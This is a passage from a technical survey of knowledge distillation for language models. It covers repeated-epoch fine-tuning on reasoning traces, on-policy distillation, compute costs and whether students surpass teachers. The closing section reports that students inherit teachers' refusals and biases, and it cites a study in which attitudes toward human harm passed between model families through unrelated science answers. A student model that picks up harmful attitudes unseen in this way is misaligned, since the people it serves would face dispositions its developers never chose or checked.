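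Olmo3-7B was overfitting badly by the usual measures. Its training loss approached zero, its validation loss rose, and it became more confident in predictions that differed from the held-out traces. Yet repeating 200 examples lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, less than training on new examples for the same number of updates. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out ability the base model already has, but they say the cause is still unknown.

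### When to stop

Kopiczko and colleagues propose adding epochs until token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that the student ranks as most likely, is close to 100%. Test scores stopped rising at about that point. For Olmo3-7B, token accuracy was 75.7% after one epoch, 92.2% after 8, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32. Token accuracy depended mostly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the size of the training set.

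The rule needs care with a small student. Qwen3-4B scored best at a token accuracy of 96.1%, and at 99.9% its score was 3.4 points lower. It memorised faster than the other two models, but its learning rate was also 50% higher, so its size may not be the only reason. The experiment also didn't test the rule on a single long run. Each score comes from a complete run, in which the learning rate had fallen to its final value. A developer who stops a 64-epoch run at epoch 16 does so while the learning rate is still high, and may get a different student from the one a complete 16-epoch run would produce.

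### Weak teachers and wrong answers

In a second experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics traces from two teachers, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. Some of the results, arranged by the number of distinct examples:

| Examples | Epochs | Score with the 0.6B teacher | Score with the 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 20.6 | 26.1 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 6.9 | 22.1 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 20.8 | 35.5 |
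| 6,400 | 1 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| 6,400 | 4 | 6.5 | 24.1 |
| 25,600 | 1 | 3.8 | 13.3 |

Repetition helped with both teachers, but new examples helped only with the stronger one. At 16 epochs, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised the score by 9.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and by 0.2 points with the tiny one.

They also sorted the stronger teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, the student averaged 34.2 when trained on traces with wrong answers and 31.6 on traces with right ones, perhaps because the wrong answers came from harder problems. This fits the earlier evidence that wrong answers do little harm in long traces, but it doesn't show that they are better. Unsorted traces gave 26.1 with the same number of examples and epochs, lower than either sorted group. Scores can evidently vary by several points depending on the run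 or which 400 examples are used.

### How much of the gain is learning to finish

Students trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer scores zero, so a student could improve its score substantially just by learning to finish within the limit.

Kopiczko and colleagues checked this for Olmo3-7B on GPQA, with 792 answers at each setting:

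| Epochs | Finished | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Among finished answers, the student trained for 16 epochs was no more accurate than the one trained for a single epoch. If the one-epoch student had finished every answer and kept its 43% success rate, it would have matched the 16-epoch student. That estimate is probably too high, because a student is more likely to finish easy questions. But even if the one-epoch student had guessed blindly on the unfinished questions, with a 25% chance of being right, its total would have risen to 30.6%. On this test, finishing more answers accounts for between two thirds and all of the gain.

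The same check for AIME would be more informative, since its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a guess is very unlikely to be right. A student may also fail to finish because of poor reasoning, not just poor formatting. No training trace was longer than 10,000 tokens, so a student that runs past 30,000 has written more than three times as much as the longest example it saw. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that early in training, students wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later, their answers became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more checking.

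The learning rate is a less serious concern. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned it on the one-epoch run with 51,200 examples and used the same rate for every run. That favours the one-epoch run, so it can't explain why repetition gave better results. But it may exaggerate the decline at 128 epochs, where a lower rate might have done less harm.

### More passes or more examples

Fixing the number of updates is an unusual constraint. A developer who has paid for 51,200 traces would not normally discard all but 400 of them, and could train on the full set for several epochs. The experiment did not test that option because it stopped at 51,200 updates.

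Ren and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B. Every run lasted 640 steps, so they fit in more data by increasing the number of examples in each step.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, 1 epoch | 92.9% | 48.0% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 94.9% | 61.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
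| 20,000 examples, 8 epochs | 95.1% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

With equal computation, eight passes over an eighth of the data gave better results than one pass over all of it. This supports the main finding of Kopiczko and colleagues, here with a larger student. Eight passes over the full set did better still but used eight times the computation. They also reversed the drop in the IFEval score, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, so after only one epoch, training on mathematics would have seemed to harm other skills.

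Ren and colleagues found that training for 16 epochs with the usual falling learning rate caused no general harm. When they doubled the learning rate and held it constant for 16 epochs, the model overfitted. Scores fell on most tests, including mathematics, and answers grew longer again.

Two earlier projects found that repetition and new data work together. In most of the experiments in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them. Liu and colleagues built seven training sets, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and scores rose with each increase in size. Adding new questions helped more than adding answers to the same ones. The largest set had nearly twice as many answers per question as the next largest, and the student model still needed five or six epochs on it.

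Whether repetition helps also depends on how the traces set out their steps. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on chains of artificial arithmetic and tested them on longer chains. Some traces grouped two operations into one step but still wrote both out, while others skipped every other operation. Repeating 6,000 of the grouped traces 64 times beat training on them once. Repeating the traces with missing operations made the models worse, probably because they memorised what they could not work out. With both kinds of trace, the models gained more from one pass over 384,000 examples than from repetition. A developer who shortens traces should therefore rely more on new examples and less on extra passes.

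### Ordinary tasks and chat data

Repetition is less useful when the answers are not reasoning traces. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on four companies' data for tasks such as customer support. With 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest at about two epochs and rose steadily up to eight. Over those same epochs, a model judge's scores for the students' work held steady or rose, so validation loss was misleading here too.

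Repeating the data did more serious harm to abilities outside the task. A Qwen3-8B model scored 0.78 on IFEval before training, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support data, and 0.34 after eight. About half of the students lost ability in this way, mostly those whose tasks involved many instructions. In one run that kept the learning rate constant for eight epochs, the score fell to 0.15, so keeping the rate high probably causes some of the damage.

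O'Neill and colleagues advise collecting new examples and training for about two epochs. In all 12 comparisons with an equal number of passes, 10,000 new examples gave a lower validation loss than 5,000 repeated ones, by 16% on average. But validation loss did not track the judge's scores, so the drop on IFEval is a better reason to stop early.

For chat data, a sensible starting point is two or three epochs, as with Alpaca and Vicuna, followed by a test on instructions unlike those in the training set. A very small, carefully chosen set may justify more epochs, as the InstructGPT and LIMA results suggest. If the answers contain facts the student model lacks, extra epochs increase the risk of hallucination.

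A developer with many thousands of long traces could start by training on all of them for about five epochs. With a few thousand or fewer, 8 to 16 epochs are worth trying. The developer should choose between the finished runs by both accuracy on held-out problems and the share of answers the student completes.

Smaller students need earlier checks for overfitting. Qwen3-4B peaked at 8 epochs while Qwen3-8B peaked at 16, and O'Neill and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model overfitted faster than 8-billion-parameter ones. Qi, Nie and colleagues (*EvoLM*, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions for 1 to 32 epochs. Its mathematics scores levelled off at about 8 epochs, but its scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then fell.

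### Repetition before reinforcement learning

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the student that scores best after fine-tuning is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning for 8 epochs gave better scores than 2 epochs before reinforcement learning but worse scores after it. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores after fine-tuning rose for up to 4 epochs, while scores after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond 2 epochs of fine-tuning.

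The likely reason is that the student's answers become less varied. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the successful ones more probable. A student that has memorised one way of writing a solution makes nearly the same attempt each time, which leaves little to compare.

Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that predict how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. They ranked differently trained copies of Llama 3 8B by each measurement and compared the rankings with those later results. The correlation was 0.75 for the ordinary test score, 0.94 for validation loss, and 0.95 for the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. So validation loss does help predict what the student can still learn, although not how well it performs now.

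Moderate repetition looks good when the student gets repeated attempts at each problem. Kopiczko and colleagues found that the share of problems Qwen3-8B solved at least once rose from 35.2% after one epoch to 70.9% after 16, then fell to 61.6% after 32. They did not then train the students with reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the 16-epoch student would also have been best afterward.

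Other results favor a moderate amount of fine-tuning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. The 1-epoch model called tools often but badly, and further training collapsed. The 16-epoch model solved more problems than the 8-epoch model, but only the 8-epoch checkpoint was a good starting point for reinforcement learning. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports that an intermediate checkpoint of a 3-billion-parameter model worked better than the final one. Stopping very early can also be a mistake. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), longer fine-tuning kept improving the results of reinforcement learning until about 3,000 steps.

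The number of epochs may matter less after a lot of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues started with two students that were 6.6 points apart on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning shrank the gap to 1.6 points, though the students also differed in their training data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) recommends training for longer when fine-tuning is the last stage and considering an earlier checkpoint when reinforcement learning follows. A developer can save a checkpoint after each epoch and test each one with repeated attempts at the same problems before choosing one for reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute.

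### Repetition before more fine-tuning

Repetition can also leave a skill fragile when the next training stage is unrelated to reasoning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions, using the same number of updates for each. The base model could already solve 94.7% of the test problems, so the training taught it no new mathematics. Sheikh then trained every copy on everyday instructions, either for one epoch at the original learning rate or for 20 updates at three times that rate.

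| Solutions in the reasoning training | Accuracy afterwards | After one epoch of instructions | After 20 updates at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| A new solution at every visit to the same 579 problems | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The three copies looked equally good until the instruction training, when only the one that had repeated the same texts lost accuracy. Repeating the problems was harmless (last row). The loss was larger at the higher rate when the solutions came from a stronger teacher, gpt-oss-120B, and the copy that repeated them fell from 95.0% to 33.7%. After only three passes, students lost no more than about three points. Sheikh found extra loss at the higher rate in every repeat of the experiment, but it ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, so its size is hard to predict.

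All of these students were trained with LoRA, which adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to each frozen parameter matrix. The larger the values in B, the more a given change in A alters the product, and vice versa. For example, if A and B were single numbers, adding 0.1 to each would raise their product by 0.21 if both started at 1, and by 0.33 if both started at 1.6. Repetition made the values in the matrices larger, and later updates then moved the model's parameters 1.6 times as far. This explanation is plausible, but Sheikh did not test it directly.

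A developer can avoid much of the problem by merging the added parameters into the model and starting a new LoRA for the next stage. With this change, the copy that had repeated its texts scored 96.2% after the epoch of instructions, although it still lost about 9 points more than the others at the higher rate. In the test with the higher rate, replacing 6.25% of the later training data with some of the original solutions removed 89% of the extra loss. Five updates of reasoning training also restored nearly all of the lost skill.

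Sampling a new answer each time a question was repeated was the safest approach in these experiments. It requires more teacher output and may not suit every skill. When Sheikh taught a model an artificial skill it lacked, repetition mainly slowed the learning, and the copy trained on new solutions lost the most in later training.

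## Training on the student's own attempts, and passing the teacher

Training on fixed answers causes exposure bias: the student practises continuing the teacher's text, but when used it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write the answers and the teacher only score them. The method has brought large gains to students that had already learned from a teacher's text. However, it takes far more computation per run than ordinary fine-tuning, and two studies from October 2026 found that replacing fine-tuning with it entirely gave little or no advantage in new skills.

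### How errors build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the harm from such mistakes can grow with the square of a sequence's length. Suppose a student departs from the teacher with probability ε at each step when continuing the teacher's text. Over T steps of its own text, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes, because it has about Tε chances to go off course and each departure can cause mistakes in up to T steps.

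For example, suppose the task is to write the same letter, A or B, T times, and the student copies the previous letter correctly 99.9% of the time. In training, the previous letter is always right. In use, one slip changes the letter, and the student then copies the wrong letter until another slip changes it back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for a case like this:

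expected mistakes = T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / 4ε

| Length T | Mistakes if each slip spoiled one letter (Tε) | Expected mistakes | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Going from 10 letters to 100 multiplies the mistakes by about 87. Growth slows after that because the student is eventually almost as likely to be on the wrong letter as the right one.

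This bound is a worst case. A student that can get back on track loses only a few steps per mistake. Let u be the largest loss that one mistake can cause if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra loss is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the student's own sequences. The checking in a long reasoning trace may keep u small.

The ordinary training loss also limits errors more tightly than the bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes students that, like language models, train on log-probabilities and use the same parameters at every step. The loss summed over a whole sequence limits how often the student departs from the teacher anywhere in that sequence, and a departure can spoil at most T steps. If the teacher always gives the same answer to the same input, the total error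 therefore grows only in proportion to T. In that case, getting the teacher's answers on the student's own attempts can't improve the guarantee without further assumptions.

If mistakes aren't recoverable, quadratic growth can return when the teacher's answers are random, as a language model's usually are. The proofs also assume that the student could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly, which a much smaller model probably can't. So the theory doesn't establish how much a small language model loses by training on fixed answers.

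Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The student acts, and the expert gives the action it would have taken at every point the student reached. The developer then adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the student. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

### On-policy distillation step by step

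Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and gives the probability that it would have assigned to each token. It writes nothing, so it can process the whole answer in one pass.
3. For each token, the training program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The result is the token's score.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The updated student then writes new answers.

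In the earlier example about the capital of Tanzania, the student has written "It is" and is choosing the next word:

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 0.10 | 0.85 | +2.14 |
| Dar | 0.70 | 0.12 | −1.76 |
| Nairobi | 0.20 | 0.03 | −1.90 |

The student will usually write "Dar" and get a negative score. Weighted by how often the student picks each word, the average score is −1.40. With its sign reversed, this average is the reverse KL divergence. Writing p for the student's distribution and q for the teacher's, it is

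KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Ordinary fine-tuning on sampled answers minimises the forward divergence, KL(q‖p), which weights each term by the teacher's probabilities rather than the student's. The student therefore incurs a large loss wherever it gives a low probability to something the teacher might write. The reverse divergence heavily penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, but adds little loss when the student ignores some of the teacher's alternatives.

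This difference matters most for a small student. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues that the teacher has more ways of answering than the student can represent, so a student trained to cover them all gives too much probability to text the teacher would rarely write. The reverse divergence lets the student concentrate on a few good ways, and *MiniLLM* reports that this produces more precise answers and better long texts. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), released in the same month, introduced a more general method called GKD, which can train on the student's own text, fixed text or a mixture of the two.

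The weighting also means that a student learns very little about answers it never writes. In the table above, the slope of the reverse divergence with respect to the logit for "Dodoma" is −0.35, compared with −0.9 in ordinary fine-tuning. If the student had given "Dodoma" a probability of only 0.001 and "Dar" the difference, the slope would be −0.009 for the reverse divergence and −0.999 for ordinary fine-tuning. Developers therefore usually fine-tune the student on a teacher's answers first.

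*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example of this scoring. A student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher gave its lowest scores to the words that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single low reward, without showing where it went wrong.

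### Gains after ordinary fine-tuning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases of distillation for Alibaba's smaller models. In the first, the student trains on teachers' answers, with and without long reasoning. In the second, it writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab quotes Qwen's comparison of this second phase with reinforcement learning:

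| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' answers only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation added 19.4 points on AIME, compared with 12.6 for reinforcement learning, and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. That total excludes the hours spent training the teacher.

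Thinking Machines Lab then tried the method on Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The best teacher was Qwen3-8B, the finished model from the same base, which worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B.

Thinking Machines Lab estimated that reaching 70% by ordinary fine-tuning would take about two million examples. On-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the computation if those examples already existed, and a thirtieth if a teacher still had to write them. The company made its estimate by extending a trend line well beyond the data, and assumed that the alternative was to add new examples, although repeating the existing ones might have helped too. It also sells the training service it used for the experiments.

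In a cleaner experiment, the company trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good way to solve problems, and the copy didn't have to repeat that search. A student also came close to its teacher after training on 5,120 different attempts at a single prompt. This fits the earlier finding that repeating a question does little harm if the answers are new.

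The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student, used to recover some of the ability lost in later training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using ordinary chat prompts, then raised the IFEval score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

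### Combining specialist teachers

Many developers now train a separate specialist for each subject with reinforcement learning and then combine the specialists in one student. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this with on-policy distillation in *MOPD*. They fine-tune a base model, train each specialist from a copy of it, and use another copy as the student. The student attempts prompts from every subject, and the matching specialist scores each attempt.

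They compared this with four other approaches on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The mathematics scores are averages over AIME 2025 and 2026, and the instruction-following scores are averages over IFBench and IFEval.

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | SWE-bench Verified | Average gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist for each subject | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
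| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Merging parameters (best version) | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning, one subject after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |

Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers did just as well at following instructions. It did worse mainly on SWE-bench, where one would expect compounding error to matter most because an agent works through many turns and an early mistake affects all the later ones. The lead over joint reinforcement learning is less secure, because on SWE-bench it is 8 of 500 tasks and the models attempted each task once.

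The method depended on specialists that came from the same starting point as the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with the much stronger Qwen3-235B, the student's mathematics score fell to 48.6, below its score before training. With a second version of the loss, which compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell below 1%. At the start, the reverse divergence between the student and Qwen3-235B was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original specialist.

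*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes one way to use teachers with a different origin. For each token, Δ-MOPD takes the change that training made to the teacher's logits and adds it to the logits of the student's starting model:

target logit = student's starting logit + (teacher's logit − teacher's starting logit)

The student then copies what the teacher learned in its specialist training, not the teacher's whole writing style. If both models started from the same parameters, the target is the teacher's own logit.

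### Comparisons with well-tuned fine-tuning

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, researchers at Apple and Duke University asked whether on-policy distillation looks good partly because the methods it is compared with are poorly tuned. They trained Qwen and Ministral students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two combinations of subjects, using specialist teachers' successful answers and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. When the specialists were the same size as the student, ordinary fine-tuning, logit distillation and two forms of on-policy distillation all recovered 93% to 99% of the specialists' gains. No method was consistently best. On subjects outside the training, students lost an average of 2.5 points with full on-policy distillation and 3.6 with ordinary fine-tuning.

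They also repeated four published comparisons. *Open-MOPD* (2026) combines specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Ma and colleagues also combine several specialists, while SKD, TCOD and ReOPD each distil one larger teacher into a smaller student.

| Comparison | Published fine-tuning score | Published on-policy score | Retuned fine-tuning score | Retuned on-policy score |
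|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-MOPD* | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

On-policy distillation's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 5.5–34.3 points to 0.1–2.8 points. For *Open-MOPD*, nearly all the improvement in fine-tuning came from removing unsuccessful answers, which qualifies the earlier finding that wrong answers do little harm in long reasoning traces. For TCOD, the researchers' first attempt at ordinary fine-tuning already scored 65.7, more than twice the published figure, so tuning explains only part of the change. They tuned three of the four comparisons on the same tests they report, which may inflate both methods' scores.

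The choice mattered more when the teachers were larger than the student. With specialists of 8 billion parameters and a student of 1.7 billion, the methods had opposite strengths:

| Method | Gains recovered, mixed subjects | Change outside the training | Gains recovered, agent tasks | Change outside the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5% | −9.2 | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 77.4% | −2.3 | 73.3% | −3.3 |

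The small student learned more of the new skills from fine-tuning than from on-policy distillation, but fine-tuning did far more damage to its other abilities. This is consistent with the results from Qwen and Thinking Machines Lab, which tested on-policy distillation as a second stage, after their students had learned from a teacher's text. The Apple and Duke researchers instead tested it as a replacement for fine-tuning.

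The second October study, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026), tested SDFT, a method in which one model is both student and teacher. The teacher is a copy of the student with the reference answer in its prompt. The student writes an answer without seeing the reference and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues compared SDFT with fine-tuning and with their own method, GCD. GCD uses the same teacher, but both models read the reference answer, so the student writes nothing during training.

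| Student | Before | Fine-tuning | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

These are averages over tool use and three sciences. The study gives the first SDFT average as 66.4, but its four scores average 63.7. SDFT scored lower than fine-tuning with every student, and it lowered Llama's score from where it started. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the student's early attempts at unfamiliar tasks are often wrong, and that the informed copy's probabilities are a poor guide to continuing a wrong answer.

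After training on tool use, SDFT preserved general abilities better than fine-tuning for three of the four students. For Llama, this benefit doesn't make up for the drop in its tool-use score from 52.6% to 35.1%.

### Compute and energy

On-policy distillation takes a lot of compute mainly because the student has to write new answers throughout training. On the mixed subjects, the Apple and Duke researchers used 383 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation of Qwen3-8B and 26 for fine-tuning it. On the agent tasks, they used 416 and 18. Writing the student's answers took 86.5% to 96% of the time in each on-policy step. The fine-tuning totals leave out the GPU-hours used to generate the teacher's answers, so the full difference is smaller for a developer who trains only once.

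The teacher adds much less time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three frozen models, one of them twice that size, lengthened a training step only from 868 to 1,043 seconds. Ma and colleagues have the teacher score finished answers while the student is still writing others, so nearly all of the scoring overlaps with the writing. The main difficulty with using many teachers is memory. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, too many to keep on the GPUs together, so the system loads one at a time. Each prompt goes to one specialist, so adding specialists doesn't add scoring work.

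Fixed answers have the advantage that a developer can reuse them. Lambert and Luccioni measured 10.6 kilowatt-hours to generate a teacher's text, whatever the student's size. Training a 1-billion-parameter student on that text took 5.35, compared with 6.30 on the original answers, because training stopped improving sooner. The number of training runs needed to recover the energy spent on the teacher is

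N = E(teacher) / [E(training on original answers) − E(training on teacher's answers)]

This gives 10.6 / 0.95, or about 11 runs, for the smallest student and about 6 runs for the one with 7 billion parameters. The larger student scored worse with the teacher's text than with the original answers, so saving energy would not by itself justify using that text. On-policy distillation leaves less to reuse, because the student's answers go out of date as it changes and the teacher has to score new ones in every run.

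### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A perfect imitator would only equal its teacher, so a student needs more than imitation to do better. One way to provide this is to check the teacher's answers, which can be as simple as comparing them with an answer key. Suppose a teacher solves each problem in a set 60% of the time, and the developer samples several answers to each problem and keeps only the correct ones. A student that imitated those answers perfectly would solve every problem in the set, and its improvement over the teacher would come from the check.

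So far, filtering has helped students approach their teachers more than pass them. In the experiments at Apple and Duke, removing failed answers raised the share of the teachers' gains that Qwen3-8B recovered through fine-tuning by 6.5 to 7 percentage points. But across four students, four distillation methods and two sets of subjects, no average reached 100% of the gains of the best same-size teachers. The experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher showed that a small teacher can help a larger student, but that is a weaker result than a student passing a strong teacher.

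The student can also average out errors that follow no pattern. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of eight wrong answers 5% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities and always gives its most likely answer will be right every time. The teacher could do the same by answering many times and choosing its most common answer, so part of this advantage comes from how each model chooses its answer. Averaging can't help where the teacher usually makes the same mistake, because the student will learn that mistake as the most likely answer.

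Kim and Rush's translation student passed its teacher in this limited sense, when both took the most likely next word. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reports a test with a teacher and student of the same size. Fine-tuning had brought the teacher to 20.5% on GSM8K. The student started at 14.4% and finished above the teacher, and on-policy training gave the best result. Both scores are low by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about strong reasoning models.

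Reinforcement learning after imitation has the best evidence for passing the teacher. The reward depends on whether an answer is correct, so the student can keep methods that the teacher never used. It works better from a good starting point, which is one reason DeepSeek's small model learned more from R1's traces than from reinforcement learning alone. After combining their specialists into one student, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction specialists from it. These reached 103% of the original specialists' gains on average. Distilling them back into one model gave 98.6%, up from 93.7% in the first round but still short of the original specialists.

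Ma and colleagues also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student beat its specialist teachers on five of seven tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and trailed by 2.2 and 0.8 points on the other two. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the loss that adds a reward for successful outcomes to the teacher's token scores. That reward could help a student pass its teacher, but leads this small on short mathematics contests could also be chance.

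A much smaller student has passed its teacher on one narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 8 billion to solve Knights and Knaves puzzles, where some speakers always tell the truth and others always lie. The student finished above the teacher's score of 64.5%, while ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training and never reached that score. The teacher was a checkpoint from step 105 of its own reinforcement learning, so 64.5% may not be the best a model of its size could do.

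### What access each method needs

| Method | Needed from the teacher | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Text | None |
| Fine-tuning on filtered answers | Text | A way to check answers |
| Logit distillation on fixed text | Probabilities of at least its likeliest tokens | Both models split text into the same tokens |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the text the student writes | The same tokens, and access throughout training |
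| Merging parameters | All its parameters | The same starting model |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | A way to check answers |

A closed API usually supports only the methods in the first two rows. Any probabilities it returns are for text the teacher has just written, but on-policy distillation needs them for the student's text. A developer could try sending every partial answer as a separate prompt and asking for one more token. However, a single trace of 10,000 tokens would then take 10,000 requests, and any student token outside the teacher's top few would still have no score. Thinking Machines Lab's run used about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, or roughly 300,000 answers to score.

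Some newer methods need still more access. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a method meant to push a student further in the direction that training moved its teacher. One version of the method requires the teacher's parameters from before reinforcement learning, so only the teacher's developer can use it unless the parameters from before and after that training are both openly released.

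A closed model that returns only text can still give feedback on a student's attempts by grading a whole answer or rewriting it, as the second model does in REDIST. The student gets corrections to its own work, but not a score for every token. Nathan Lambert argues that the strongest closed models are too expensive to use as graders throughout reinforcement learning, and that developers mainly use their text for fine-tuning. A developer who wants a score for every token will usually choose an open-weight teacher from the student's own family.

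## Behaviour the student picks up along with the skill

A student also takes on some of its teacher's behaviour, including behaviour the developer did not choose. Refusals, phrasing and the teacher's name appear in the training text, so a student can learn them from any teacher. It can also pick up some preferences from text that never mentions them. This transfer is usually strong only when teacher and student started as the same model, but one 2026 study found that attitudes to human harm passed between model families through ordinary answers to science questions.

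### Refusals, tone and names

Gudibande and colleagues tested their imitation models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead language models to write abuse. The more ChatGPT text a student had trained on, the less toxic its output was, because it had learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT does. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of a teacher's safety training without paying people to write refusals. The student also picks up the teacher's biases in the same way.

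Next-token training is enough to explain why a student picks up its teacher's refusals. Suppose the training set has hundreds of harmful requests, and the teacher begins nearly all its answers to them with "I'm sorry, but". Each example makes the student more likely to begin that way after similar requests. Once it has, the most likely continuation is a refusal, which the student could already write after pretraining. Stock phrases and layouts spread in the same way, which is why the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT sounded like it even when they were wrong.

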